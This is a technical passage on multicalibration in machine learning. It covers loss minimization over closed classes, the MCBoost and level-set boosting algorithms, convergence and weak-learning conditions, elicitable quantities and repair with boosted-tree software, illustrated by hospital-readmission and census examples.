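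Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, examine the same effect for Boolean circuits. They call a circuit a supersimulator if no test of limited size can distinguish its random labels from the real ones, even when the test is polynomially larger than the circuit. Earlier arguments seemed to show that a simulator must be larger than the tests it has to pass, but they require the result to hold for every size. A supersimulator's size may depend on the function it imitates. In one of their examples, the size is polynomial in the input length, but the exponent may be as large as 10³⁰⁰. The hundredth squaring in the network example likewise gives a number with about 10³⁰ digits. These results show that such predictors exist, but they don't help in choosing a network.

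### An election with many bad sizes

Błasiok and colleagues show that no proof using closure alone could substantially lower the bound on the number of bad sizes. They use n-juntas, which are functions of many yes-or-no inputs that depend on at most n of them. Repairing an n-junta with an auditor that depends on k inputs gives an (n + k)-junta, so at most k/α sizes are bad. The result concerns multiaccuracy, where the auditors do not take the prediction as an input.

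Their example is a majority vote. 101 people vote yes or no by tossing fair coins, and y is 1 if yes wins and 0 otherwise. A predictor that uses at most 100 of the votes omits at least one. Let the auditor be 1 if one such omitted vote is yes and −1 if it is no. This vote is independent of the prediction, so its correlation with the residual equals its correlation with y. It changes the outcome only if the other 100 votes are tied, which happens about 8% of the time, and the correlation is half that probability, about 0.04.

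So every size from 0 to 100 is bad for any error just below 0.04. At these sizes, every predictor in the class fails, including the minimizer. The general limit for this error is about 630 bad sizes. Starting from the constant prediction's loss of 0.25 lowers the limit to about 158, which is not far above the true number of 101. For auditors that depend on k votes and any α up to about 0.025, Błasiok and colleagues construct elections with at least k/(6π²α) bad sizes, which is within a factor of about 60 of the upper limit.

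The election is hard for juntas but very easy for neural networks. Subtracting 50 from the number of yes votes and clipping the result to [0, 1] gives exactly 1 if yes wins and 0 otherwise, and the clipping takes two nodes. The example therefore leaves open whether networks have many bad sizes, but it does show that proving a better limit for networks requires some property other than closure.

### What the theorem leaves out

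The main gap is between the best network of a given size and the one that training finds. If the trained network's loss is 0.01 above the lowest for its size, that excess, ε, alone allows an error of 0.1, even if adding nodes would not help. Nobody can measure ε for a large network, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Błasiok and colleagues present the theorem as a result about what networks can represent, and it does not cover gradient descent or any other training method.

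The proof works even if the trained network is not globally optimal, as long as no repair with a k-node auditor would lower its loss by much. Nakkiran and colleagues prove a local equivalence of this kind for language models and extend it from cross-entropy to any proper loss. But a repair adds nodes, whereas gradient descent changes the weights of a fixed network. To make the same correction, gradient descent would have to repurpose some existing nodes, and no one has proved that it does.

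The theorem also concerns expected loss over the population, while training minimizes loss on a sample. With enough data for a network's size, the two losses are close and the guarantee carries over, but known bounds on the difference are too loose for most networks people use. Błasiok and colleagues consider training that uses each example only once more promising, because every step then uses fresh data from the population. When they wrote the paper in 2023, developers trained most large language models this way. Even so, one has to assume that training comes close to a minimum.

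Someone with a trained network of 50,000 nodes also cannot tell from the theorem whether 50,000 is a bad size. They would need to compare the best loss at that size with the best loss at a slightly larger size, and they know neither. Training a slightly larger network gives only a rough indication. If its loss is much lower, the smaller network's loss was well above the best for the larger size, so the proof does not rule out a bias. If its loss is about the same, the larger network may have trained badly. The theorem also does not help in choosing k, which determines the groups the guarantee covers. Auditing the network on fresh data for the groups of interest is more direct.

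### Why this is not free fairness

Błasiok and colleagues explicitly warn readers not to conclude that minimizing loss automatically makes predictions fair. Multicalibration is only one notion of fairness, and it protects smaller groups less. It also covers only groups that an auditor can identify from x. For example, if the data do not record race and the other features do not reveal it, no auditor can check the predictions by race, and a network can meet the theorem's guarantee while being badly wrong for one racial group.

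Lowering the loss can also conflict with other notions of fairness. One of these, separation, requires people with the same outcome to have the same average score in every group. Suppose two groups of equal size have return rates of 30% and 50%, and three quarters of the variance in outcomes is irreducible. Liu and colleagues prove a bound which implies that, in this case, even the true probabilities violate separation by at least 0.075 on average. A model whose loss is close to the minimum must also violate separation by at least about this much.

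Błasiok and colleagues recommend that anyone concerned about particular groups look beyond the training objective. An audit may show that a group needs more data, more informative features or a different architecture. They also note that correcting the bias an audit finds in a group lowers the loss, so even a team rewarded only for accuracy has a reason to act on it.

### Can a class be both closed and easy to train?

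Błasiok and colleagues leave open whether any class is closed under repair, allows efficient loss minimization and gives multicalibration for an interesting collection of groups, or whether some theorem rules this out. Loss can be minimized efficiently over linear models, but they are not closed under repair. Decision trees, neural networks and branching programs (a generalization of decision trees) are closed, but no known algorithm provably finds the loss minimizer for them efficiently.

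For a short list of groups, such a class is easy to find. The hospital could divide its patients into eight cells, by age group, diabetes and earlier stays, and allow any prediction in each cell. The minimizer then predicts each cell's return rate. If an auditor depends only on the cell and the prediction, any repair that uses it stays in the class. The minimizer is therefore perfectly multicalibrated for both groups, even if the true risk depends on many other facts. This approach fails for long lists, because 50 overlapping groups can create 2⁵⁰ cells, more than a million billion.

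Multicalibration can be computationally infeasible for rich collections of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that learning a multicalibrated predictor is as hard as weak agnostic learning for the same collection. In weak agnostic learning, whenever some rule in the collection correlates noticeably with the labels, the learner must find a rule that has some correlation with them. Casacuberta and colleagues describe agnostic learning as both necessary and sufficient for multicalibration. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the time needed for multicalibration must in general grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups. This is infeasible for collections as large as the set of all 100-node networks, so a class that answers the open question can guarantee multicalibration only for collections where weak agnostic learning is easy.

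Later work gives partial answers. Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025) obtain multicalibration from a single fit of a tree ensemble in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, but they assume that a second fit would hardly lower the loss. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to language models built from recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time. Here the auditor is a program of limited size that tries to tell the model's continuations from real text. Minimizing the ordinary next-token loss is enough to leave such programs almost unable to tell the two apart, without anyone training or specifying one. As with the theorem for ordinary networks, the guarantee depends on reaching a low enough loss.

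*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) avoids the need for a closed class by minimizing more than once. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon object that the neural-network theorem does not show how to find the auditors against which a given network is multicalibrated. In their method, each round minimizes squared loss over a fixed class of functions that take x and the previous round's prediction as inputs. The method stops when a round lowers the loss by less than α − τ, where τ is the most by which each round's loss may exceed the lowest in the class. Since the loss starts at 1 or less, at most 1/(α − τ) rounds can lower it by α − τ or more, which is 125 rounds if α = 0.01 and τ = 0.002.

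The final predictor's guarantee depends on which corrections the class contains. If they include adding any multiple of an auditor b(x) to the previous prediction, the final predictor is multiaccurate. If they also include making that change only where the previous prediction falls in a chosen interval, the final predictor is multicalibrated after a final rounding. The class for each round can therefore be much simpler than one that contains all its own repairs, as long as an algorithm can efficiently minimize squared loss over it.

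## Repairing a predictor by boosting, and why this is not one training run

A predictor can be multicalibrated even if it comes from a class that does not contain the repaired versions of its predictors. The original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues repairs a predictor until no auditor finds a bias, then returns whatever predictor results. Each repair lowers the loss, much like ordinary training, but the algorithm does not search for the lowest loss in any fixed class. The result can depend on the starting predictor.

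### The original algorithm

The algorithm appeared at a conference in 2018, and later papers call it MCBoost. It needs a collection of groups, a tolerance α and a grid width w.

1. Start with any predictor, such as the constant 1/2, and cut the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of width w.
2. For each group and each interval, take the slice of group members whose current prediction lies in the interval. Skip the slice if it holds less than a fraction αw of the group.
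3. Compare the slice's average prediction with its average outcome. If they differ by more than α, add the difference to every prediction in the slice and clip the results to [0, 1].
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no slice needs a repair.
5. Replace the predictions in each interval by their average.

There are 1/w intervals, so the skipped slices together hold less than a fraction α of any group. The original definition of multicalibration exempts up to a fraction α of each group.

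Take the 500 hospital patients with score 0.2, and let the groups be everyone, patients over 65 and patients with diabetes. With a tolerance just under 0.05 and a fine grid, the algorithm could make these repairs:

| Slice | Patients | Old prediction | Return rate and new prediction | Fall in squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65, at 0.20 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.00200 |
| Diabetes, at 0.30 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.00100 |
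| Over 65, at 0.30 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.00100 |
| Everyone, at 0.20 | 400 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.00100 |
| Over 65, at 0.15 | 100 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.00025 |
| Diabetes, at 0.15 | 100 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.00025 |
| Everyone, at 0.15 | 200 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.00050 |

Patients over 65 without diabetes return 20% of the time, so their initial score was right. The repairs move their prediction to 0.30, then 0.20, then 0.15, and finally back to 0.20. A repair can thus make the prediction worse for some people in the slice. But every repair lowers the squared loss over the whole population, and after seven repairs the prediction for each of the four cells equals its return rate. Seven similar repairs correct the patients with score 0.6, and the loss goes from 0.200 to 0.188.

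### Why the repairs come to an end

By the repair lemma, a bias of β allows squared loss to fall by at least β². For a slice, we can improve this bound. If the slice holds a share q of the population and has average bias b, its indicator c gives β = qb. Since c is 1 on the slice and 0 outside it, E[c²] = q, and the best step lowers the loss by β²/E[c²] = qb². The last column of the table lists these amounts.

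Let p be the share of the smallest group. Every slice that the algorithm repairs has q of at least αwp and a bias above α, so each repair lowers the loss by at least α³wp. The constant 1/2 has a loss of 0.25 and no loss is below zero, which leaves room for at most

1/(4α³wp)

repairs. With α, w and p all equal to 0.1, this is 25,000. The bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove has the same form but a larger constant, because their algorithm works with noisy estimates of each slice's average. The hospital needed only 14 repairs, and the bound is so much higher because it assumes that every repair is the smallest one possible.

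Since repairs only lower the expected loss, a company can repair a model it has already trained without losing accuracy, apart from the effects of rounding and sampling. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also handle a collection of candidate models at once by adding the level sets of every candidate to the list of groups. The resulting predictor has an excess loss less than 6α above that of the best candidate. At α = 0.01 this gap could be up to 0.06, five times the entire excess loss of the hospital's score, so the guarantee is weak unless α is very small.

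### Finding a biased group

When there are only three groups, the algorithm can check every slice. If the groups are all conjunctions of four attributes, or all small decision trees, checking every slice takes too long, and finding a miscalibrated one becomes a learning problem. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a weak agnostic learner for this. They take one level set at a time, label each person in it with half the residual and everyone else with 0, and use the learner to find a function that correlates with these labels.

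The learner may return a function that is not one of the groups. The algorithm can still add a multiple of that function, because the repair lemma holds for any function with values between −1 and 1. The difficulty is that the learner has to detect a weak signal. A slice of the smallest allowed size with the smallest bias produces a correlation of only α²wp/2, which is 0.00005 when all three parameters are 0.1.

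The hardness result in the last section comes from the reverse step, which uses a multicalibrated predictor as a weak agnostic learner. Suppose some rule in the collection has a correlation of ρ with labels between −1 and 1. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues fit a predictor that is α-multicalibrated for those labels and output only its sign. They show that the sign still has a correlation of about ρ/4 − 4α with the labels, unless a constant guess or a very small group already explains the pattern.

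### Boosting one level set at a time

Globus-Harris and colleagues replace the search for a biased group with ordinary least-squares regression. Their method rests on a different description of multicalibration. Take a class of functions that stays the same when we multiply a member by a constant or add a constant to it, as linear functions and regression trees do. A predictor f is perfectly multicalibrated for this class exactly when, at every value v that it predicts,

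E[(y − v)² | f(x) = v] ≤ E[(y − h(x))² | f(x) = v] for every h in the class

In words, no member of the class has a lower loss than f on any of f's level sets. One direction follows from applying the repair lemma inside a level set. If h reveals a bias on the level set where f = v, then v plus a small multiple of h has a lower loss there, and that function is also in the class. For the other direction, suppose f is calibrated and h has a loss lower than f's by d on that level set. Then the average of h(x)(y − v) there is at least d/2, so h reveals a bias.

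The second direction needs calibration. If f predicts 0.3 for people to whom the event never happens, the function h = 0 has lower loss, but h = 0 has no correlation with anything. The class contains the constant function 1, which detects this bias, so multicalibration for the class includes calibration.

The algorithm, LSBoost (for "level set" or "least squares"), follows directly. For auditors with values between −1 and 1:

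1. Round the predictions to a grid of multiples of 1/m, where m = 2/α.
2. On each level set, find the member of the class with the lowest squared loss on the people in that level set.
3. Replace the predictions in each level set by the predictions of its regression, and round again.
4. If the loss fell by at least α/2, go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop and return the predictor from before the last round.

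Here α bounds the squared error averaged over level sets. If some auditor has an error above α, the regressions lower the loss by more than α, because they do at least as well as a repair on every level set. Rounding to the nearest grid point moves a prediction by at most 1/(2m) and so adds at most 1/m = α/2 to the loss. The loss still falls by more than α/2, so the algorithm continues. It can therefore stop only when no auditor has an error above α. Since the loss starts at 1 or less, the algorithm stops after at most 2/α rounds. For α = 0.01, that is at most 200 rounds, each with up to 201 regressions.

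The two-feature example needs one round. The best additive predictor gives 0.3 to everyone with a = 0 and 0.7 to everyone with a = 1, and puts no weight on g. With α = 0.01, the algorithm fits one linear regression to each of these level sets:

| Level set | Regression | New prediction, g = 0 | New prediction, g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 + 0.2g | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 − 0.2g | 0.8 | 0.6 |

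These are the true probabilities, and the loss falls from 0.21 to 0.20. A second round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops. If we start from the constant 0.5 instead, there is only one level set, so the first round is an ordinary linear regression on the whole population. The second round then fits a separate regression on each level set of the result, which corrects errors that the single regression could not.

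With a tolerance of α = 0.2, the algorithm would ignore an improvement of 0.01 and return the additive predictor, whose squared error averaged over level sets is only 0.01.

### Regret for each predicted value

The condition on level sets resembles swap regret, an older idea from online learning, where a forecaster makes a prediction every day and then sees the outcome. The forecaster has swap regret if replacing every prediction of some value v with another value u would have lowered the total loss. These replacements work like the output adjustments that test a predictor for calibration. Globus-Harris and colleagues extend the test to multicalibration by letting the replacement for v be a function of x.

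*Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and Reingold, 2023) turns the idea into a learning goal. Ordinary agnostic learning requires a predictor to do nearly as well as the best single function in a class. In swap agnostic learning, the predictor has to do nearly as well as an adversary who sees its level sets and picks the best function in the class for each one separately. The additive predictor in the two-feature example does as well as the best linear function of a and g, but it falls short of the adversary by 0.01 because the adversary can pick the two regressions in the table above.

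They define swap multicalibration in the same way, by allowing a different auditor on each level set:

Σ_v P(f(x) = v) · max_c |E[c(x)(y − v) | f(x) = v]|

The usual error takes the maximum outside the sum, so the same auditor must be used on every level set. The main theorem is that three conditions are equivalent, up to at most a squaring of the error: swap multicalibration, swap agnostic learning for squared loss, and a swap version of omniprediction for all well-behaved convex losses. Squared loss alone is therefore enough for the strongest of these guarantees, provided that the competitor can change from one level set to the next, which it cannot do in ordinary training.

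The 2018 algorithm achieves the stronger condition without modification, because it keeps going as long as any group has a bias on any sizeable level set. A predictor from another source needs rounding first. If its usual multicalibration error is α, rounding to a well-chosen grid gives a swap error of at most about three times the cube root of α. Gopalan and colleagues are therefore right to call the two notions essentially the same in theory, but the conversion is too loose to rely on in an audit, since even α = 0.0001 gives a bound of about 0.14.

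### What gradient boosting keeps fixed

Gradient boosting, the usual way to train an ensemble of trees, also adds corrections round by round. For squared loss, each round fits a small tree to the residuals y − f(x) and adds a multiple of it to the model. The residuals change between rounds, but every round tries to reduce the same loss over the same set of models, those that equal the starting predictor plus a weighted sum of small trees.

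In the two-feature example, sums of single-split trees can only be additive functions of a and g, so gradient boosting with these trees never gets below a loss of 0.21, however many rounds it runs. Level-set boosting with the same trees splits each level set on g and reaches 0.20. Deeper trees would let gradient boosting represent the product ag too, but a richer collection of groups would then require repairs that sums of those deeper trees can't represent.

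Multicalibration boosting differs from gradient boosting in several ways, the first being the data used for each regression. Gradient boosting always fits to the full dataset with new labels. Level-set boosting keeps the original labels and fits to subsets determined by the current predictor's outputs, so nobody can list the regression problems in advance. In the hospital example, the slice of diabetic patients with a prediction of 0.30 was empty until the first repair.

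For multiaccuracy, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a simpler version of their algorithm that only corrects the average prediction in each group. It is a standard descent method for a fixed problem, and it checks the same groups throughout. The multicalibration algorithm checks slices that depend on earlier results, so reusing one sample for every check risks fitting the sample's noise. To limit this risk, it submits its current guess for a slice to a procedure that returns the sample average, with some noise added, only if the guess is clearly wrong.

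The final predictor also has a different form. To score a new patient, we have to replay the rounds in order, because the output of each round determines which function applies in the next. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues build the predictor as a chain of small circuits, each of which adds a constant if the person belongs to a certain group and the current prediction lies in a certain interval. These circuits can't be reordered, whereas the trees of a gradient-boosted model can be summed in any order. The chain also usually lies outside the class that supplied its parts. In the two-feature example, two linear functions and a level set combine to produce a product.

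The set of all chains with T rounds is a fixed class, but boosting does not minimize the loss over it, because each round takes the best next step without revising earlier ones. Even a true minimizer over that class could still have a bias that would take round T + 1 to repair. Neural networks of a fixed size have the same closure problem.

Training is meant to find the lowest loss in the class, while these procedures stop when no remaining violation exceeds the tolerance, whatever the loss. Suppose the hospital runs the 2018 algorithm on the same data and three groups, but starts from the constant 1/2 instead of its score. The first repair changes every prediction to 0.4, the overall return rate. That constant is already multicalibrated for these groups, so the algorithm stops with a loss of 0.24. When it starts from the hospital's score, it ends with a loss of 0.188. Both results are multicalibrated,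 but only the second helps much in deciding whom to call after discharge.

Finally, level-set boosting rounds the predictions to a grid at each step, which gradient boosting does not need to do. Rounding can raise the loss slightly, and it puts people from different earlier level sets into the same new one. A finer grid limits the increase in loss but leaves fewer people in each level set for the next regression.

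### Where the repairs lead, and how fast

Until recently, most analyses only bounded the number of rounds. In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) study which predictor the process approaches if it runs forever, for squared loss, cross-entropy and other smooth losses. Let F be the set of all weighted sums of corrections the auditor can supply, together with the limits of such sums. Under their conditions, the predictors approach a minimizer of the loss over all functions formed by adding a member of F to the starting predictor. For squared loss, this minimizer is the function in that set closest to f*.

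Boosting is sometimes ordinary training. If the auditors are a fixed list of groups, or combine groups only with level sets of the starting predictor, F is known before the first round, and boosting minimizes the loss over a fixed span. The limit is then unbiased for everything in F, but not necessarily on its own level sets. If the auditors instead use level sets of the current predictor, the corrections in F depend on the predictors along the way, so the run determines the set over which its limit is optimal. This is why the hospital's two starting points lead to different limits.

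The result also shows which functions a boosted predictor is multicalibrated against. With one-split trees as auditors, for example, the guarantee extends to long sums of such trees, which can describe far more complicated patterns than one tree can. A finite run gives only an approximate guarantee. If the procedure stops because the largest violation it finds is below α, the bias for any function in F is at most 2α/κ times that function's size, where κ is the fraction of the best available correlation that the auditor is sure to find. If the auditor always finds at least half of that correlation, the bound is 4α times the function's size. Nobody can measure κ for a real tree-fitting program, so the stopping rule certifies multicalibration only as far as we trust the auditor to find violations.

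The repair lemma gives a convergence rate. If T repairs correct biases β₁, …, β_T, the squares of these biases add up to at most 1, so the smallest bias is at most 1/√T. In *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) prove the same rate for a variant already in use at web scale. Over T rounds, the smallest change to the predictions is of order 1/√T, and so is the multicalibration error on the training data. At this rate, cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes a hundred times as many rounds.

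Squared loss allows much faster convergence. Both papers show that the remaining distance can shrink by a constant factor each round, though Haimovich and colleagues require extra smoothness conditions on the functions fitted in each round. In Ye and Li's version, the gap between the current loss and its limit falls by at least a fraction κ²/4 per round. The gap halves within about 11 rounds when κ = 0.5 and within about 277 when κ = 0.1. The auditor's quality therefore matters more than the number of rounds anyone is likely to run.

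These rates describe how quickly the procedure fits, and on a finite sample the procedure can fit noise. Haimovich and colleagues found in experiments on real data that the method needs early stopping on held-out cases. Ye and Li saw the same in simulations, where they knew the true pattern. With more groups and finer intervals, the repaired predictor was better calibrated but could have a slightly higher squared loss than one from traditional boosting, particularly when the slices held few cases. The repair lemma still holds, because it concerns biases in the population, while a repair based on 20 people may correct a bias that exists only among those 20.

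### When multicalibration forces the best predictions

The hospital's constant prediction of 0.4 is multicalibrated and nearly useless, because its three groups are too few to reveal who is at risk. Globus-Harris and colleagues identify exactly which classes rule this out. Their weak learning condition concerns every set S of inputs that has positive probability:

If f* has a lower squared loss on S than the best constant, then some member of the class does too.

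A tiny improvement over the constant is enough, even if the member is far from f*. They prove that, for a class that allows rescaling and adding constants, every perfectly multicalibrated predictor equals f* if and only if the class meets this condition.

To prove this, suppose f is multicalibrated but has a higher loss than f*. Then f* has a lower loss than f on some level set of f, where f is constant. By the condition, some member of the class also has a lower loss than f there, which contradicts the characterization of multicalibration. Conversely, suppose the condition fails on a set S. Consider the predictor that gives the average outcome for everyone in S and the true probability for everyone else. No member of the class can be used to detect a bias in this predictor, but it is not f*.

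Linear functions of a and g meet the condition in the two-feature example. On all four inputs together, a linear function lowers the loss from 0.25 to 0.21, and on any three or fewer, some linear function matches the true probabilities exactly. A predictor that is multicalibrated for linear functions must therefore equal the true probabilities, even though those are not linear in a and g. Functions of g alone do not meet the condition, because the average outcome is 0.5 for both values of g. Conjunctions of fewer than k bits also do not meet it in the parity example.

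Earlier analyses of boosting for regression assumed that the learner could succeed on arbitrarily relabelled data. This assumption lets boosting drive the error to zero, but it implicitly requires outcomes to have almost no randomness. Level-set boosting never changes the labels, so its condition can require an improvement only where one is possible. If the condition holds with a margin δ, meaning that a member of the class reduces the loss by more than δ wherever f* does, the algorithm gets within 2δ of the lowest possible loss in at most 2/δ² rounds. For δ = 0.01, it gets within 0.02 in at most 20,000 rounds.

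The corresponding result for an arbitrary, approximately multicalibrated predictor is much weaker. With 100 level sets, it guarantees a loss within 0.03 of the best only if the squared error is at most about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is far too small for an audit to confirm. A low measured multicalibration error is therefore no evidence that a model's predictions are close to optimal.

A relative version of the condition is easier to satisfy. Let C be a second class that also allows rescaling and adding constants, and suppose the first class can improve on a constant wherever C can. Then a predictor that is multicalibrated for the first class is also multicalibrated for C, and its squared loss is no higher than that of the best member of C. Auditing with simple functions can therefore protect groups that only more complex functions describe.

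### Experiments with level-set boosting

Globus-Harris and colleagues first tested their algorithm on artificial data with known correct answers. They generated a million points with two features and labelled each with the height of a surface made of four cones. With 500 level sets and single-split trees, the algorithm stopped at round 199 and closely approximated the surface, including on a million new points. On a second, hillier surface, trees of various depths succeeded, but linear regression gave a noisy result on new points. Linear functions apparently could not improve the predictor on some level sets where improvement was possible.

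They then predicted income from ten facts about each person, such as age, education and occupation, using 500,000 US census records. They capped incomes at $100,000, rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1, and held back a fifth of the records for testing. The comparison was with ordinary gradient boosting using the same kind of base model:

| Base model | Squared loss on test data | Calibration error on test data |
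|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Gradient boosting did not improve after the first fit | Gradient boosting did not improve |
| Trees with one split | Lower for level-set boosting over 100 rounds | Much lower for level-set boosting |
| Deeper trees | Lower for gradient boosting in the end | Gradient boosting did not minimize it |

The first row matches the theory's prediction, since a sum of linear functions is linear. With deeper trees, level-set boosting overfitted more than gradient boosting. Each round of level-set boosting can fit a separate tree to every level set, so it adds complexity much faster, and rounds of the two methods are not comparable. The paper suggests checking each update on separate data as a remedy, but does not test this.

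Level-set boosting was also faster for a given number of trees, because the regressions on different level sets can run in parallel. Fitting 1,000 trees of depth three took 46 seconds with 50 level sets and 337 seconds with scikit-learn's gradient boosting. Some of that difference is probably due to the software, not the method.

The main limitation is that the census comparison reports calibration over the whole population, not within groups. It supports the claim that level-set boosting improves calibration, and that it does so without losing accuracy when the base models are simple. The results don't show whether the predictions were also calibrated for, say, older women in a particular occupation.

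### Which quantities can be multicalibrated

So far the target has been a probability, or the average of a numerical label such as income. We may instead want to predict the median, a high quantile or the variance of the label. A quantity is called elicitable if some loss has its lowest expected value exactly at that quantity. Squared loss elicits the mean, and the pinball loss, a tilted version of absolute error, elicits any chosen quantile. In *The Statistical Scope of Multicalibration*, Noarov and Roth (2023) prove that, under mild technical conditions, multicalibration is possible for a continuous quantity if and only if the quantity is elicitable.

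Otherwise, multicalibration can be impossible. Variance is an example. Suppose everyone in one half of the population has label 0 and everyone in the other half has label 1. The variance within each half is zero, so a perfect predictor of variance predicts 0 for everyone. But the labels of all the people with that prediction are half 0 and half 1, so their variance is 0.25. Even the perfect predictor is therefore miscalibrated on the whole population, and no predictor of variance can be calibrated on both halves and the whole population at once.

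An elicitable quantity cannot fail in this way. A level set pools people with the same prediction, and the expected loss on the pool is a weighted average of each person's expected loss. If the same value minimizes each person's expected loss, it also minimizes the average. A repair algorithm can also use the loss to measure progress, since every correction lowers it, as with squared loss for means. Noarov and Roth give a general algorithm of this kind, which extends the earlier methods for means and quantiles.

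Some quantities that can't be multicalibrated alone can be multicalibrated together with a second quantity. If we predict the mean and the variance together and form level sets from both numbers, the two halves of the population get the predictions (0, 0) and (1, 0), so they fall in different level sets. Similarly, expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, can be multicalibrated together with the quantile where those cases begin. Banks and insurers use many other risk measures that reweight the distribution of losses. Noarov and Roth show that none of these can be multicalibrated alone, except for the mean, quantiles and two close variants of quantiles.

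## Running the repair with standard boosted-tree software

Level-set boosting groups people by predicted value and fits a separate regression to each group. Standard software can do nearly the same thing in one call if we add the current prediction to the data as an extra column. A decision tree can then split on "prediction at least 0.3" as well as on "over 65", so a single leaf can hold the older patients with predictions between 0.3 and 0.4. We don't need to choose a grid of prediction values, because the program picks its thresholds from the data. The loss is squared loss or cross-entropy, and LightGBM and XGBoost, two widely used boosted-tree libraries, need no changes.

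One round starts from a predictor f₀ and fits a sum of trees h that takes both x and f₀(x) as inputs. For squared loss the new predictor is

f₁(x) = f₀(x) + h(x, f₀(x))

and for cross-entropy the addition takes place on the log-odds.

### Why one fit is not enough

If the fit reaches its minimum, the first-order condition gives

E[c(x, f₀(x)) · (y − f₁(x))] = 0

for every auditor c that the trees can express. Multicalibration of f₁ would need c(x, f₁(x)) in this formula. The fit has made the new residual uncorrelated with auditors that see the old prediction, and the new prediction may sort people quite differently. The two conditions coincide if f₁ equals f₀, that is, if the fit changed nothing.

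Let g₁ and g₂ be independent fair bits marking membership in two groups, and start from the constant prediction 0.5. Suppose each tree makes one split on the prediction and one on a group. In the first round everyone has the same prediction, so splitting on it separates no one, and each tree depends on only one group. The best sum of such trees is 0.15 + 0.3g₁ + 0.4g₂.

| g₁ | g₂ | True probability | After round 1 | True minus predicted | After round 2 |
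|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.15 | +0.05 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.85 | +0.05 | 0.9 |

After the first round, the errors average to zero within each group and over the whole population. An auditor given a prediction of 0.5 for everyone can check only these averages. But the new predictor gives four different values and is off by 0.05 at each, so its ECE is 0.05.

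In the second round the extra column holds 0.15, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.85, and the trees can split on it. They add 0.05 to every prediction, subtract 0.1 where the old prediction was at least 0.3, and add 0.1 back where the old prediction was at least 0.7. Every prediction then equals the true probability. The squared loss falls from 0.1875 to 0.185, and a third round changes nothing.

The repair needs the thresholds. If we run the second round with linear regression on g₁, g₂ and the first prediction, the first prediction is an exact weighted sum of the other columns. The regression therefore searches the same functions as before and returns the same answer, however often we repeat it. Logistic regression behaves the same way if we feed back its log-odds. Feeding back its probability adds one new curve to the class, which may help a little but can't fit an arbitrary pattern of errors.

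Globus-Harris and Livni Navon give an example with a single continuous feature x, uniform between 0 and 1. The true probability is 0.4 for x below one half and 0.6 above. The least-squares line is 0.35 + 0.3x. (They give a steeper line, 0.2 + 0.6x, but their conclusion holds for both.) Its calibration error is about 0.042, and rounding the predictions to ten bins leaves that error unchanged. Linear updates can only produce another line, so every later round ends with the same line as the first. An update that applies only where the prediction is below 0.5 could flatten that half of the line to 0.4.

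### When a single fit is enough

Jin and colleagues use the same trees as the two-group example, with one split on an already trained model's prediction and one on group membership. They prove that if the model's predictions take finitely many values, adding a sum of such trees is the same as adding a separate linear function of the groups at each value. Their fit is therefore close to the first round of level-set boosting with linear regressions, but without the rounding.

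They then assume "loss saturation", which means that a second fit, with f₁ in place of f₀, would lower the squared loss by at most some small ε_loss. To measure multicalibration error we still have to round f₁ to finitely many values. If rounding raises the loss by ε_round, then for every group the absolute errors, summed over level sets, come to at most

√(ε_loss + ε_round)

The proof uses the repair lemma again. If the rounded predictor had an error above α for some group, a further fit starting from it could lower its loss by more than α². A fit starting from the unrounded predictor would reach a loss at least as low, since its trees can reproduce the rounding. But that fit lowers the unrounded predictor's loss by at most ε_loss, and rounding raised the loss by only ε_round, so α² cannot exceed ε_loss + ε_round.

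In the two-group example, a second fit lowers the squared loss by 0.0025 and there is nothing to round, so the bound on the error is 0.05. The error after round 1 is exactly 0.05 if we count the whole population as a group. Rounding a calibrated predictor to the midpoints of ten equal bins raises the squared loss by up to 0.0025, which by itself allows an error of 0.05. With 100 bins, the allowed error falls to 0.005.

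No theorem guarantees that the assumption holds for a given model and dataset, and Jin and colleagues construct a case where it fails. The outcome is a weighted sum of three independent bits plus a small multiple of their parity, and the starting prediction is constant. Trees that split on only two of the bits can't represent the parity of all three. After one fit, the predictor takes eight distinct values, all wrong, and a second fit corrects them all. They call the case unrealistic because a real starting model would already carry information about the outcome.

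To check the assumption on real data, they ran the second fit on six tasks. Three use Californian census records, with about 50 groups each, to predict income, whether income exceeds $50,000, and commuting time. The others estimate age from photographs of faces, classify skin lesions, and detect toxic comments. On the test data, the second fit lowered the squared loss by 0.0001 for the income threshold and by less than 0.00001 for the three numerical targets. It raised the loss slightly for toxic comments and by nearly 0.002 for skin lesions.

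These small numbers are encouraging, but they don't establish that the assumption holds. A perfect second fit could never raise the loss, so an increase shows that the software overfitted. We can infer little from the increase about how much a better fit might have lowered the loss. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the true ε_loss includes an optimization error they cannot measure.

They also compared calibration in the worst group, using a version of ECE that smooths over nearby predictions instead of putting them in bins:

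| Task | Original model | Multiaccurate linear fit | Level-set boosting, best grid | One tree fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.291 | 0.169 | 0.144 | 0.089 |
| Income above $50,000 | 0.282 | 0.094 | 0.090 | 0.087 |
| Toxic comments | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| Age | 0.111 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| Income | 0.155 | 0.057 | 0.072 | 0.044 |
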